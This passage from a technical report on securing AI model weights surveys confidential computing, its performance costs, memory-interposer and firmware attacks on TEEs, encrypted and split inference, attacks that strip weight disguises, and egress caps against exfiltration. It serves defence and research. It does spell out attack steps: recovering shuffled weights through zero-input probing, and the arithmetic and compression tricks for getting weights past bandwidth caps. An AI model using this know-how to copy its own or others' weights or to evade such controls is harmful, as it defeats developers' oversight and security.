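| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network and storage | Plaintext weights, keys or the contents of running memory |
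| Key-release authority | Approved hashes and the key service's settings | Administrative control of the servers, by default |

In this design, the developer supplies the image and knows what it contains, so the customer, rather than the developer, has to worry about the image, which might leak prompts. Nvidia doesn't require either side to show the other all its source code. Instead, the two sides agree on signed files, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key. Nvidia says high-security deployments may still need a source review or evidence from a reproducible build.

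One version of the architecture uses confidential VMs directly, and another uses Kubernetes, which puts each group of containers in its own small confidential VM. Nvidia made the Kubernetes software generally available in May 2026, according to Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*. Neither version can use Nvidia's features for sharing one GPU among several VMs.

Nvidia also describes a tested set-up that uses software from the security company Fortanix to check attestation and manage keys. Staff can't log in to the confidential VM remotely, and the VM can connect only to Fortanix's services and other approved addresses. Each test machine had eight RTX PRO 6000 cards with about 96 GB of memory per card. Nvidia supports only one of these cards per confidential VM, so a protected model could use about 96 GB, roughly a tenth of what a 1 TB model needs. Eight B200s in one confidential VM could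 hold a model of that size.

The location of the key service matters as much on the customer's premises as in a cloud. Fortanix offers its services online or on the customer's premises. Under Nvidia's rules, the developer controls the policy for releasing the key, but the customer might own the machine that enforces it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that another party hosting the key service could technically decrypt the weights if only software rules prevent it. A developer that doesn't trust the customer with the model would be safer hosting the key service elsewhere.

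Nvidia reports that SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, works with the computer maker Dell to protect its model weights with confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs at customers' sites. The speech-recognition company Deepgram does the same for its voice models with Fortanix. Nvidia also offers a version called Confidential Bare Metal, in which an AI developer runs and verifies whole dedicated servers without having to trust the company that provides them.

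### Protecting prompts instead of weights

Many confidential AI services exist to protect users' data, which is a separate goal from protecting weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a service can protect prompts, weights or both. The developer protects the weights by checking the attestation report before releasing a key, and the user's software protects a prompt by checking the report before sending the prompt.

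A service can therefore protect the weights while leaving prompts exposed. In one of the paper's designs, the cloud company decrypts each prompt before passing it into the TEE, so it can read every conversation, though it can't read the weights.

Model Vault Encrypted, from the Canadian AI company Cohere, has the opposite priority. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, it aims to stop everyone involved in running the service, including Cohere, from reading prompts and answers. The customer's software checks the TEE through Intel's attestation service. It then encrypts each request with a key created inside the TEE, so the systems that route the request handle only ciphertext. Cohere makes the code inside the TEE open source and its builds reproducible so that customers can check it, but some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies remains closed.

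Cohere's hardware should also keep the cloud company from reading the weights while the model runs. But Cohere could store a plaintext copy of the weights on an ordinary server without breaking its promise to customers, because that promise covers only their prompts and answers.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is similar to Cohere's service. It runs requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, and is meant to keep those requests private even from Apple. Nvidia says its GPUs will help Apple expand the system. Apple's use of confidential computing to protect requests doesn't show that a developer can safely put secret weights on a stranger's machine.

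The same hardware can protect both model weights and user data. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes joint work with the Tinfoil open-source project on a system that does this. The developer packs the weights into an encrypted container image and releases the key only after checking the TEE. The user checks it separately before sending any data. The developer and the user must both accept the same software, because a program that keeps the weights secret could still record the user's prompts.

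## What does confidential computing cost, and what does it leave exposed?

An operator that loses a third of its throughput to confidential computing needs 50% more servers to handle the same traffic. Published figures for the loss range from under 1% to nearly 40%, so it matters which figure applies to a large commercial model.

The low figure comes from a Stanford University prototype. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré ran language models on a protected H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. With a model of 32 billion weights and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, protection added just under 1% to the response time. Jain and colleagues give an added delay of 10 to 20% as a reason why most serving runs unprotected. They took that range from earlier work instead of measuring it themselves.

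Both figures can be right, because the Stanford results varied widely. With 256-token prompts, confidential computing reduced the number of queries served per second by about 22% for a model with 3 billion weights, but by only 0.3% for one with 32 billion. The losses also grew at batch sizes of 32 or more. Biderman and colleagues consider such batches unusual for online chat, but a busy commercial service may run much larger ones.

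### Why small models lose more

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured large matrix multiplications on an Nvidia B300 at 99.8% of their normal speed. The delay comes from the link between the host and the GPU. During every decoding pass, the host sends the GPU many short instructions to start operations and reads back the generated tokens. Confidential computing encrypts this traffic and adds a fixed delay to each exchange, however little data it carries.

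Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed one such instruction on a B200 at 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In their test, vLLM sent about 185 instructions per pass, which gives an added delay of

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The model had 9 billion weights and normally took 4.5 milliseconds per pass for a batch of eight. Confidential computing added about 2.25 milliseconds to each pass, which cut throughput by a third. A larger model or batch needs more computing per pass, but the added delay stays about the same, so it would lengthen a 45-millisecond pass by only 5%.

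Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown from confidential computing more to small data copies than to instructions. A protected GPU handles a program's copies one at a time, even when the software tries to run several at once. On one B300, a 27-billion-weight model lost 26% of its throughput, and nearly all of the loss came from a single type of small copy that had become 44 times slower.

Both teams recovered much of the loss by changing the software. vLLM normally prepares the next pass while it is still reading back the results of the last one. Under confidential computing the copies queue up anyway, so this overlap only adds work. When Yin and Wang turned it off, the loss in one test fell from 21% to 9%. SGLang had been losing 34 to 39% with a small model. Asad and Grunseid patched it so that a separate thread waits for the copies, and on one GPU the time per token returned to its level without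 confidential computing.

### Serving on several GPUs

Blackwell also encrypts traffic on the links between GPUs, which adds a second overhead. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption took 11 to 18% of the links' bandwidth. When an operator splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs, the GPUs have to combine their partial results over these links in every layer. The effect on serving depends on how much of each forward pass the GPUs spend exchanging data.

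MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, was tested on eight B200 GPUs. Confidential computing added about 3% overhead with answers of 2,048 tokens and 14% with answers of 256 tokens. The overhead was higher for short answers because processing the prompt sends a large amount of data between the GPUs, and this step makes up more of the total work when the answer is short.

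With four GPUs instead of eight, the loss from confidential computing was only 1.5%, and output was 94% of the eight-GPU token count. Operators therefore have a good reason to run each copy of the model on four GPUs, but eight GPUs would then hold two complete copies instead of one.

Nvidia published its own measurements in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, using a B300 server and a model of 397 billion weights. The table compares the results for which the testers reported prompt and answer lengths.

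| Measured by | Hardware | Model size (weights) | Tokens in / out | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 1 H100 | 3 billion | 256 / 48 | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | 1 H100 | 32 billion | 256 / 48 | 0.3% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300, default software | 27 billion | About 1,000 / 1,000 | 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, patched software | 72 billion | 1,024 / 256 | Under 1% |
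| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s, patched software | 229 billion | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, patched software | 229 billion | 1,024 / 2,048 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, patched software | 229 billion | 1,024 / 256 | 14% |
| Nvidia | B300 server, patched software | 397 billion | 1,024 / 1,024 | 2 to 7.5% |
| Nvidia | B300 server, patched software | 397 billion | 8,192 / 1,024 | 1 to 3.6% |

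Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is near the favourable end of its own results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala, both confidential computing companies, so all the Blackwell figures come from parties with an interest in the results. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 results also come from single runs. Still, the measurements consistently show that a large model on well-tuned software loses a few per cent of its performance, and that untuned software can lose a quarter or more. A service that needs 1,000 servers without confidential computing would need about 31 more at a 3% loss and about 540 more at a 35% loss.

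These figures don't include the extra time it takes to load a model. Yin and Wang measured transfers from host to GPU at 11 GB per second with protection and 55 without it. At the slower speed, filling one accelerator with its 125 GB share of a trillion-weight model takes about 11 seconds instead of just over two. Poor software makes loading much slower still. vLLM's usual loader took 287 seconds to load a model of only 59 GiB. The same load took 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang redesigned the loader for protected GPUs. An operator that can't start replicas quickly has more reason to keep spare ones running, with the weights already in memory.

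Confidential computing also slows the movement of KV caches. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the wait for the first token more than doubled when the engine had to retrieve a stored cache from host memory. Asad and Grunseid add that a protected GPU can't exchange data directly with a network card, so the data must pass through the host's processor. This makes it harder to run prefill and decode on separate machines, as many large services now do. An emerging standard called TDISP would let a confidential VM treat a GPU or network card as part of its protected area, which should remove much of this detour. As of June 2026, the hardware and drivers in their test system did not support it.

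### Attacks through the memory socket

A confidential VM encrypts its ordinary memory, but the memory modules sit in exposed sockets on the motherboard. In 2025, three groups of researchers attacked TEEs by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities built a device called Battering RAM for less than 50 euros. According to KU Leuven, an attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The device behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it broke AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects individual programs, on servers with DDR4 memory.

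WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, records DDR4 traffic instead of redirecting it. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* concludes that WireTap revealed little new about SGX's limits but made an attack much cheaper. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two projects' interposers at $50 to $1,000.

Neither attack worked on the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail*, by a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, described one that did, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Intel and AMD processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory traffic can tell when a value recurs. The researchers used these patterns to extract secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys from fully updated machines.

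*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system kernel. The kernel requirement would stop a visitor who has only physical access to the server, but a dishonest operator already controls the host's kernel.

The stolen attestation key puts the weights at risk even though the interposer doesn't touch the GPU, whose HBM is sealed inside the chip's package. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's protection relies on the CPU's TEE to attest to the host's security, so an attacker with that key can make an unprotected host pass as a protected one. The researchers ran GPU workloads outside any TEE while passing attestation. A key management service (KMS) that accepted the forged report would send the attacker the decryption key for the weights.

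### How the chip makers replied

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. Both had also shown little concern about Battering RAM because it requires physical access, according to SecurityWeek. These responses are consistent with the threat models for confidential computing, which Keysight notes have always excluded physical attacks.

Nvidia makes a similar exclusion. RAND requires TEEs to protect against physical attacks at SL4, and elsiejang1 notes that RAND cited Nvidia's H100 documentation to show that GPUs did not yet do so. These exclusions matter because the cloud provider has the easiest access to the motherboard. They are public, but a developer who reads only that confidential computing "protects data from the cloud provider" could easily miss them.

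### Attacks that need no device

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors that needs no interposer. The researchers ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip, then used a flaw in its access controls to read the secret from which it derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret can sign reports listing newer firmware than the machine is running, so requiring up-to-date firmware would not keep the attacker out.

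Milan is one of many cases. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX, on which Nvidia's GPU protection depends. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying changes in encrypted memory. Manufacturers can often fix flaws in software or firmware, but the weakness that TEE.fail exploits is part of how the processors encrypt memory.

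### Gaps in the design

Some exposure remains even if nobody breaks the hardware. A TEE keeps outsiders away from the inference engine but doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the engine itself. The NEAR AI intruder exploited SGLang while it was running inside a TEE. The protected area of a GPU server is also large, because it includes a whole virtual machine with its operating system and drivers.

Confidential computing also leaves gaps in the network. If a replica spans two protected groups of GPUs, the engine has to encrypt the traffic between them itself. Yin and Wang found that even within a group on B300 servers, a developer can't check the operator's software that decides which GPUs can communicate through the shared switches. The developer can verify the GPUs and see that the links appear healthy, but attestation doesn't cover that software or the routes it sets.

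A single unprotected machine in a replica can expose its share of the weights, and many of the chips that serve leading models have no TEE of their own. The table shows TEE support in early 2026, according to elsiejang1's survey of public documentation.

| Chip | TEE on the chip? | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | |
| AMD Instinct | No | AMD processors can extend their TEE to the GPU over an encrypted link |
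| Google TPU | No | Verified start-up on the newest TPUs, confidential VMs on the host |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No | Amazon's Nitro system isolates the server and can verify software before it decrypts the weights |

A Google representative confirmed the TPU entry at a workshop in October 2025 and said Google might add the feature to its roadmap if more customers asked for it. Google has since announced Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' private data on TPUs, but it has published little about the chips' role in protecting that data. In May 2024, Google's safety framework had listed TPUs with confidential computing under its highest security level.

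This matters most for a developer like Anthropic, which serves Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Anthropic could restrict its most sensitive models to Nvidia GPUs, but would then lose much of the capacity and price competition that led it to use several suppliers.

Confidential computing also replaces trust in the operator with trust in chip makers, whose signing keys are used to authenticate the hardware. A thief who copied these keys, or a government that forced a manufacturer to misuse them, could produce reports that make fake hardware appear genuine. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on Nvidia and AMD in this way. Their demonstration also required trust in Microsoft, because Azure's virtual machines ran code that outsiders couldn't inspect.

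Protected mode also turns off detailed GPU profiling, which leaves engineers with fewer tools for diagnosing faults that appear only in production. Asad and Grunseid had to use a debug mode to see where the time went, which isn't an option when the weights must stay secret.

How confidential computing affects abuse monitoring depends on what the service protects. If it protects only the weights, the developer can still read prompts at the gateway and look for misuse. If it also hides prompts from the developer, automated filters have to run inside the TEE, and any route for passing suspicious conversations to human reviewers weakens the promise of privacy.

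### Is it worth having?

The experts RAND consulted agreed on few things, but elsiejang1 notes that confidential computing was one of two measures with "overwhelming agreement". The case for it is that it shuts out many people who could otherwise steal the weights. Without it, anyone who controls the hypervisor can copy the weights remotely, perhaps from many servers at once. Nvidia argues that with confidential computing, a developer no longer has to trust the host's operating system or the hypervisor. A thief on the operator's staff would then need a hardware attack or a flaw in the TEE.

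The case against confidential computing is that an intelligence service can find someone to carry out the hardware attack. RAND calls for confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, the levels it designed for state attackers, but the TEEs that researchers broke in 2025 do not meet its condition on physical attacks. Confidential computing also does not resolve Habryka's concern about a cloud company whose executives approve the theft, since they could also approve access to the motherboard.

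Guards, cameras and maintenance records may reveal that a thief has opened a server. But the thief might need to open only one badly guarded server, because an attestation key stolen from it can be used elsewhere. A developer can reduce this danger by releasing weights only to individual processors that it knows are in guarded buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a related check that ties a confidential VM to the data centre where it runs. Such checks help against an outsider with a stolen key, but much less against the staff of the approved data centre.

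The argument for adopting confidential computing is therefore strong where a developer already rents servers in well-guarded buildings, because it removes most administrators' access and reduces throughput by only a few per cent. The argument for relying on it to send weights somewhere new is much weaker. Nvidia launched its Confidential Bare Metal version on October 21, 2026. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), the servers may belong to business customers as well as cloud companies. A business customer that wanted the weights would have the server on its own premises and as much time as it needed, and the equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000.

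## Can a model run on hardware that never sees usable weights?

Confidential computing still puts plaintext weights in the accelerator and relies on the hardware to keep the operator out. Some researchers have tried to avoid trusting the hardware by having it compute on encrypted or disguised numbers. The methods with the strongest guarantees are far too slow for a large model, and researchers have broken many of the faster ones.

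### Computing on encrypted numbers

A toy version of homomorphic encryption shows how a server can multiply a number it can't read. The client picks a secret number, say 1,009. To send the value 6, the client adds a random multiple of the secret:

6 + 47 × 1,009 = 47,429

The server multiplies this by its weight, 3, and returns 142,287. The client divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 18, which is the correct product. Addition works the same way.

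The toy scheme is easy to break, so real schemes add random noise, which grows as the server computes. CKKS suits language models because it handles approximate decimals, but it allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh the encrypted data in a slow step called bootstrapping.

In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) generated text this way with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. On one Nvidia H100, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each new token took 544 seconds. A 500-token answer would take more than three days at that rate. Most of the time per token went to 1,072 bootstraps, which took about 0.37 seconds each.

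Bootstrapping for Meta's Llama 3 8B is projected to take 0.44 hours per token, even with a context of only 32 tokens. Without encryption, an H100 can read all 16 GB of the model's weights in about 5 milliseconds, so encrypted generation would be more than 300,000 times slower.

Reading a prompt is less slow, because the server can process all its tokens together. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times are consistent with *LLM-Redactor* (2026), which puts the slowdown for full language models at 10,000 to 100,000 times. Software is improving quickly. TurboFHE ran BERT-Base, a small older model, about 24 times faster than an earlier program's reported time. Encrypted generation would need several more gains of that size to be practical.

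Besides being slow, these language-model systems let the server read the weights, as in the toy example. Kanpak and Unat's server holds the weights in plaintext, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) treats the weights as public information. Both systems hide the user's prompt from the server, but they don't hide the model from whoever runs it.

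A developer could encrypt the weights as well, but multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an extra, compute-intensive step. The weights would also use much more memory. With one group of settings that You and colleagues tested, an encrypted number can use about 750 bytes instead of one or two, so a 1 TB model might grow to hundreds of terabytes.

### Splitting each weight between companies

Multi-party computation can hide the weights from the machines' operators. It splits each number into shares that look random on their own, and each company's servers receive one share. Suppose that only the last two digits of any number count. A developer could then split the weight 3 into 71 and 32, because they add up to 103. If the input is 6, the calculation is:

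Company A: 71 × 6 = 426, which becomes 26  
Company B: 32 × 6 = 192, which becomes 92  
Together: 26 + 92 = 118, which becomes 18

Neither company has learned that the weight was 3, but both have seen the input. To hide the input *y* as well as the weight *x*, the companies need shares of three numbers prepared in advance: random *a* and *b*, and their product *c*. They reveal only the differences *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random, and use them to work out shares of the product:

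x × y = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

The companies have to exchange messages for each such multiplication, and other steps of the model need more complex exchanges. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *PUMA* that LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per token. The newer *FuseFSS* (2026) runs on two servers with one GPU each and needs fresh key material for every inference.

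The method's protection depends on who holds the shares. *SecureRouter* (2026) gives one share to the user and the other to the model provider. This hides the weights from the user, but the provider already has them. A developer that wanted to hide weights from cloud companies would have to rent servers from at least two and trust them not to combine their shares. Each company would need enough memory for a share at least as large as the model.

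### Letting an untrusted GPU do the arithmetic

Split execution gives up some of that security for speed. A TEE on the server's processor keeps a small secret, and an ordinary GPU outside the TEE does most of the multiplication. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, trace the approach to Slalom, a 2019 system that hides the model's inputs. The TEE adds a random mask *r* to the input *x* before sending it to the GPU, then subtracts the mask's effect from the result:

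(x + r)W − rW = xW

With an input of 6, a mask of 40 and a weight of 3, the GPU calculates (6 + 40) × 3 = 138. The TEE subtracts 40 × 3 = 120 and gets 18. The mask hides the input from the GPU, but the weight is still exposed to it.

Hiding the weights by the same method would mean sending the GPU W + R, where R is a full matrix of random numbers. The TEE would then have to calculate xR to correct the result. As Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out, that takes as much work as calculating xW in the first place. Designers have therefore used disguises that are cheaper to undo. Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes all rely on one or more of these four:

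| Disguise | How the TEE undoes it | What remains visible to the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each column of weights by a secret number | Divides the results | The direction of every column |
| Shuffle the columns | Puts the results back in order | Every column, in a different place |
| Change a small fraction of the weights | Subtracts the effect of the changes | All the other weights |
| Add a low-rank matrix, like a LoRA adapter | Subtracts the effect with two small multiplications | Everything outside the few directions the matrix covers |

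### Why the disguises fail

A column's direction is the set of proportions between its numbers. Multiplying the column (3, 4) by 10 gives (30, 40), which has the same proportions, and moving the column elsewhere in the matrix also keeps them the same. If a company made its secret model by fine-tuning a public one, the public model will have a very similar column, such as (3.1, 3.9). An attacker can compare each disguised column with all the public ones and pair those that point in nearly the same direction. This reveals the original order, and comparing the lengths of the paired columns gives an estimate of the secret multipliers.

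Attackers have used public models this way for several years. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes how to strip the masks from a system called ShadowNet and then undo its shuffling with a public model. In 2025, Wang and colleagues showed that five widely used defences left the directions of the weight columns intact. They proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes each column's direction by adding a different multiple of one secret column to it.

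Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak after about a year. Every column contains some of the same secret column, so they could estimate that column from the whole matrix and remove it. They then matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns to the public model. Their rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on at least 94% of test inputs.

Zhou and colleagues attacked all four disguises combined. Their rebuilt models averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% for an attacker with the undisguised weights and 63% for one with only the public model and a little training data. The largest model they tested had 1.5 billion weights. They also designed a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns together, which lowered the attacker's average to the level of the public model. But they tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting it to the new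 disguise, and don't claim that the disguise is secure in general.

These attacks need a public parent model, which the largest closed models don't have. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need one. The attack is on a design based on TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and masks some of the values passing between the TEE and the GPU to keep an observer from working out the shuffle.

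The weakness comes from the cost of the masks. With a fresh mask every time, Llama 3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token. When the TEE instead mixed ten prepared masks in random proportions, the wait fell to 3.61 seconds. But every mask is then a combination of the same ten, and an attacker who controls the rest of the machine can exploit this in three steps:

1. The attacker sends the TEE inputs made only of zeros, so that only the masks come back. A dozen or so samples reveal every direction the masks can take.
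2. The attacker builds a filter that removes anything in those directions.
3. The attacker sends inputs with a single 1 among the zeros and filters the results to see where each 1 ends up, which reveals the shuffle.

In a simulation of the protocol, recovering one layer's secrets took about 6 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. At that speed, recovering all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The recovered model scored exactly the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version. The attack time grows only in proportion to the number of prepared masks.

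Stronger masks need a faster trusted chip to undo them. The MOSAIC system uses one trusted GPU and several untrusted ones. *Maverick* (2026) tested MOSAIC with three untrusted Nvidia H200s, which held 290 GB of masked weights and took 479 milliseconds per token. Maverick's own system outsources the same kind of arithmetic to one untrusted GPU and generates text 10 to 12 times faster.

A developer with enough protected Nvidia GPUs could run the whole model on them, usually slowing it by a few per cent. Split execution is more attractive where protected GPUs are scarce or the accelerator has no TEE, as with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. With those chips, the trusted part would have to run on the host's processor, and designers using that arrangement resorted to weak disguises for the weights.

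### Split designs that protect prompts

Some recent systems use the same division of work to protect users from the company that runs the model. Talaria keeps the weights on the provider's GPU and the user's data in a confidential VM, and masks the values the VM sends to the GPU. According to *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, the masking cut the share of prompt tokens an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5% to 1.34%.

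Talaria's masks are also combinations of a fixed set, which the provider's GPU receives during setup. This looks like the same weakness that Saini and colleagues exploited, although here it would endanger prompts. Talaria does protect the weights from the user, because the VM receives too few results to solve for them.

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the values the GPU receives, in an amount calculated to limit what anyone can learn from them. With models of 3 and 4 billion weights, this was nearly twice as fast as running everything in a confidential VM without a GPU. As in Talaria, the GPU has the real weights, so the method doesn't hide the model from a cloud company.

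### Scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, leaves the weights unencrypted but makes them harder to reassemble. It relies on the difference between virtual addresses, which programs use, and physical addresses, which identify places on the memory chips. Software can move data to a different physical address while the inference engine keeps using the same virtual one, as long as the software updates the GPU's address map to match.

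CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order, so that someone watching the PCIe link can't tell which comes first. It scatters the weights around the GPU's memory in 2 MB pages and can reshuffle them later. It also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on the L40S cards they had used for their memory-copying attack. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the model's address ranges stored in one continuous physical piece fell from 91% to 2%. The attack tries different orders of the copied pieces until the model gives a known correct answer. On an unprotected card, it had rebuilt 11 GB in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it failed to rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. That amount fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

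The protection adds little delay once the model is running. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown between shuffles, and each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The extra PCIe traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, but it also slowed loading, by 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-weight model and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. At that rate, a trillion-weight model could take up to 20 minutes longer to load, or perhaps two or three minutes longer if eight GPUs loaded their shares in parallel. An operator that adds replicas to meet sudden demand might turn off the extra traffic.

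The evidence that shuffling protects against eavesdroppers on the PCIe link is weaker, because it comes from a simulated Hermes attack on a small two-class classifier. Shuffling reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing.

Trying every order is also a crude way to reassemble the pages. CloakLM doesn't alter the weights, so at two bytes per weight, each page still holds about a million of them in the right order. An attacker could probably use patterns in those weights to find neighbouring pages, much as the attacks on split execution used directions. If the model was fine-tuned from a public one, matching its pages to the public model's should be fairly easy.

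The attacker might not need to work out the order of the memory pages. Jain and colleagues assume the attacker cannot read the map from virtual to physical addresses, but Nvidia GPUs normally store that map in their own memory. A complete copy of the memory could therefore include the map needed to put the pages back in order.

Jain and colleagues describe CloakLM's goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they assume the host can be trusted, including its operating system and hypervisor. CloakLM may slow down an outsider who gets a raw copy of the accelerator's memory. It isn't designed to stop a cloud company that controls the hypervisor, or an intruder who has taken over the inference engine and can read the weights in their proper order.

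## Can weights be stopped from leaving after a break-in?

An intruder who can read a model's weights still has to get them out of the data centre. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that the only two ways to do this are to carry them out on a storage device or send them over the internet. The internet route gives the defender an advantage because weights are unusually large for a secret. A password takes up a few bytes, while the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples takes up 1 TB. At four bytes per token, a 500-token answer is about 2 KB, so the model is as large as 500 million such answers.

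An operator can therefore enforce a strict egress limit and still serve its customers. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) argued that such a limit could work even if an intruder controlled every inference server. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

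The equipment that enforces the cap has to be separate from the servers, because an intruder who controls a server can switch off any limit in that server's software. Gateways like those in NIST's draft, which already enforce usage limits, could also enforce the cap.

### How long 1 TB takes

Suppose a busy server generates 10,000 tokens per second. Its answers then need very little bandwidth:

10,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 40,000 bytes per second  
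1 TB ÷ 40,000 bytes per second = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days

But a thief who controls many servers can take a different slice of the model from each. The table shows how long it takes to send 1 TB in total.

| Servers the thief controls | 1 gigabit per second each | 10 megabits per second each | 40,000 bytes per second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 289 days |
| 100 | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 3 days |
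| 10,000 | Under 1 second | 80 seconds | 42 minutes |

The operator therefore needs a cap on the whole site as well as on each machine, and a way to notice when many servers send slightly more than usual at the same time. The site's cap must still allow customers' normal traffic, and a hundred of these servers together generate a million tokens per second.

Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guesses that OpenAI sends about 1 TB of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model. The calculation contains an error, and its inputs give about 4 TB. A reader of the post estimated that each data centre sends 1 to 10 TB a day and that models are 1 to 10 TB in size. On those figures, a thief who used all of one data centre's permitted output would need between a few hours and ten days to take a model.

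Such a thief would leave customers without answers, and somebody would soon notice. A more careful thief would use only the spare capacity the operator allows for bursts of traffic. If the cap is 25% above normal output, sending 1 TB would take one server more than three years, or a hundred servers about 12 days. The spare capacity grows at night, when customers send fewer requests, unless the cap falls with traffic.

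### Compressing the answers

The operator can set a lower cap if it compresses answers before they cross the boundary. Greenblatt proposed running the same small, less sensitive model on both sides of the boundary to predict each next token, so that the server sends only enough information to correct the predictions. Predictable words then take almost no data to send. Weights are much harder to compress than text, so the lower cap slows a thief far more than it slows customers.

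Rinberg's post reports that a 7-billion-weight model compressed chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, and to 9% with adapters trained for particular subjects. If the service sends 1 TB of text a day, this compression would extend the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from one day to about five or ten.

A more extreme method could in theory extend it to 250 days. A small model drafts an answer and improves it by sending the large model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits leave the protected side. On the harder tests, the method fixed only 7 to 38% of the problems the small model had got wrong, and Rinberg considers it unready for real use.

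### What Anthropic has disclosed

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, as part of its ASL-3 protections. *Activating ASL3 protections* calls the limits "preliminary" and lists them among more than 100 security controls. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief who had compromised much of the company's systems would still struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

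Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) puts these limits first among ten notable controls. It claims only that they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Anthropic doesn't claim that its ASL-3 protections stop state attackers who use novel methods.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, still listed the egress limits. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have a known gap. These accounts also don't give the size of the limits or explain how they work on Anthropic's cloud partners' networks. Other developers may use similar limits without announcing them.

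### Ways around a cap

A thief can compress the weights too. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimate that compression designed for theft could make a model up to 16 times smaller with little loss, which would cut the 289 days in the example to 18. A model that the operator already stores at four bits per weight probably has less room to shrink.

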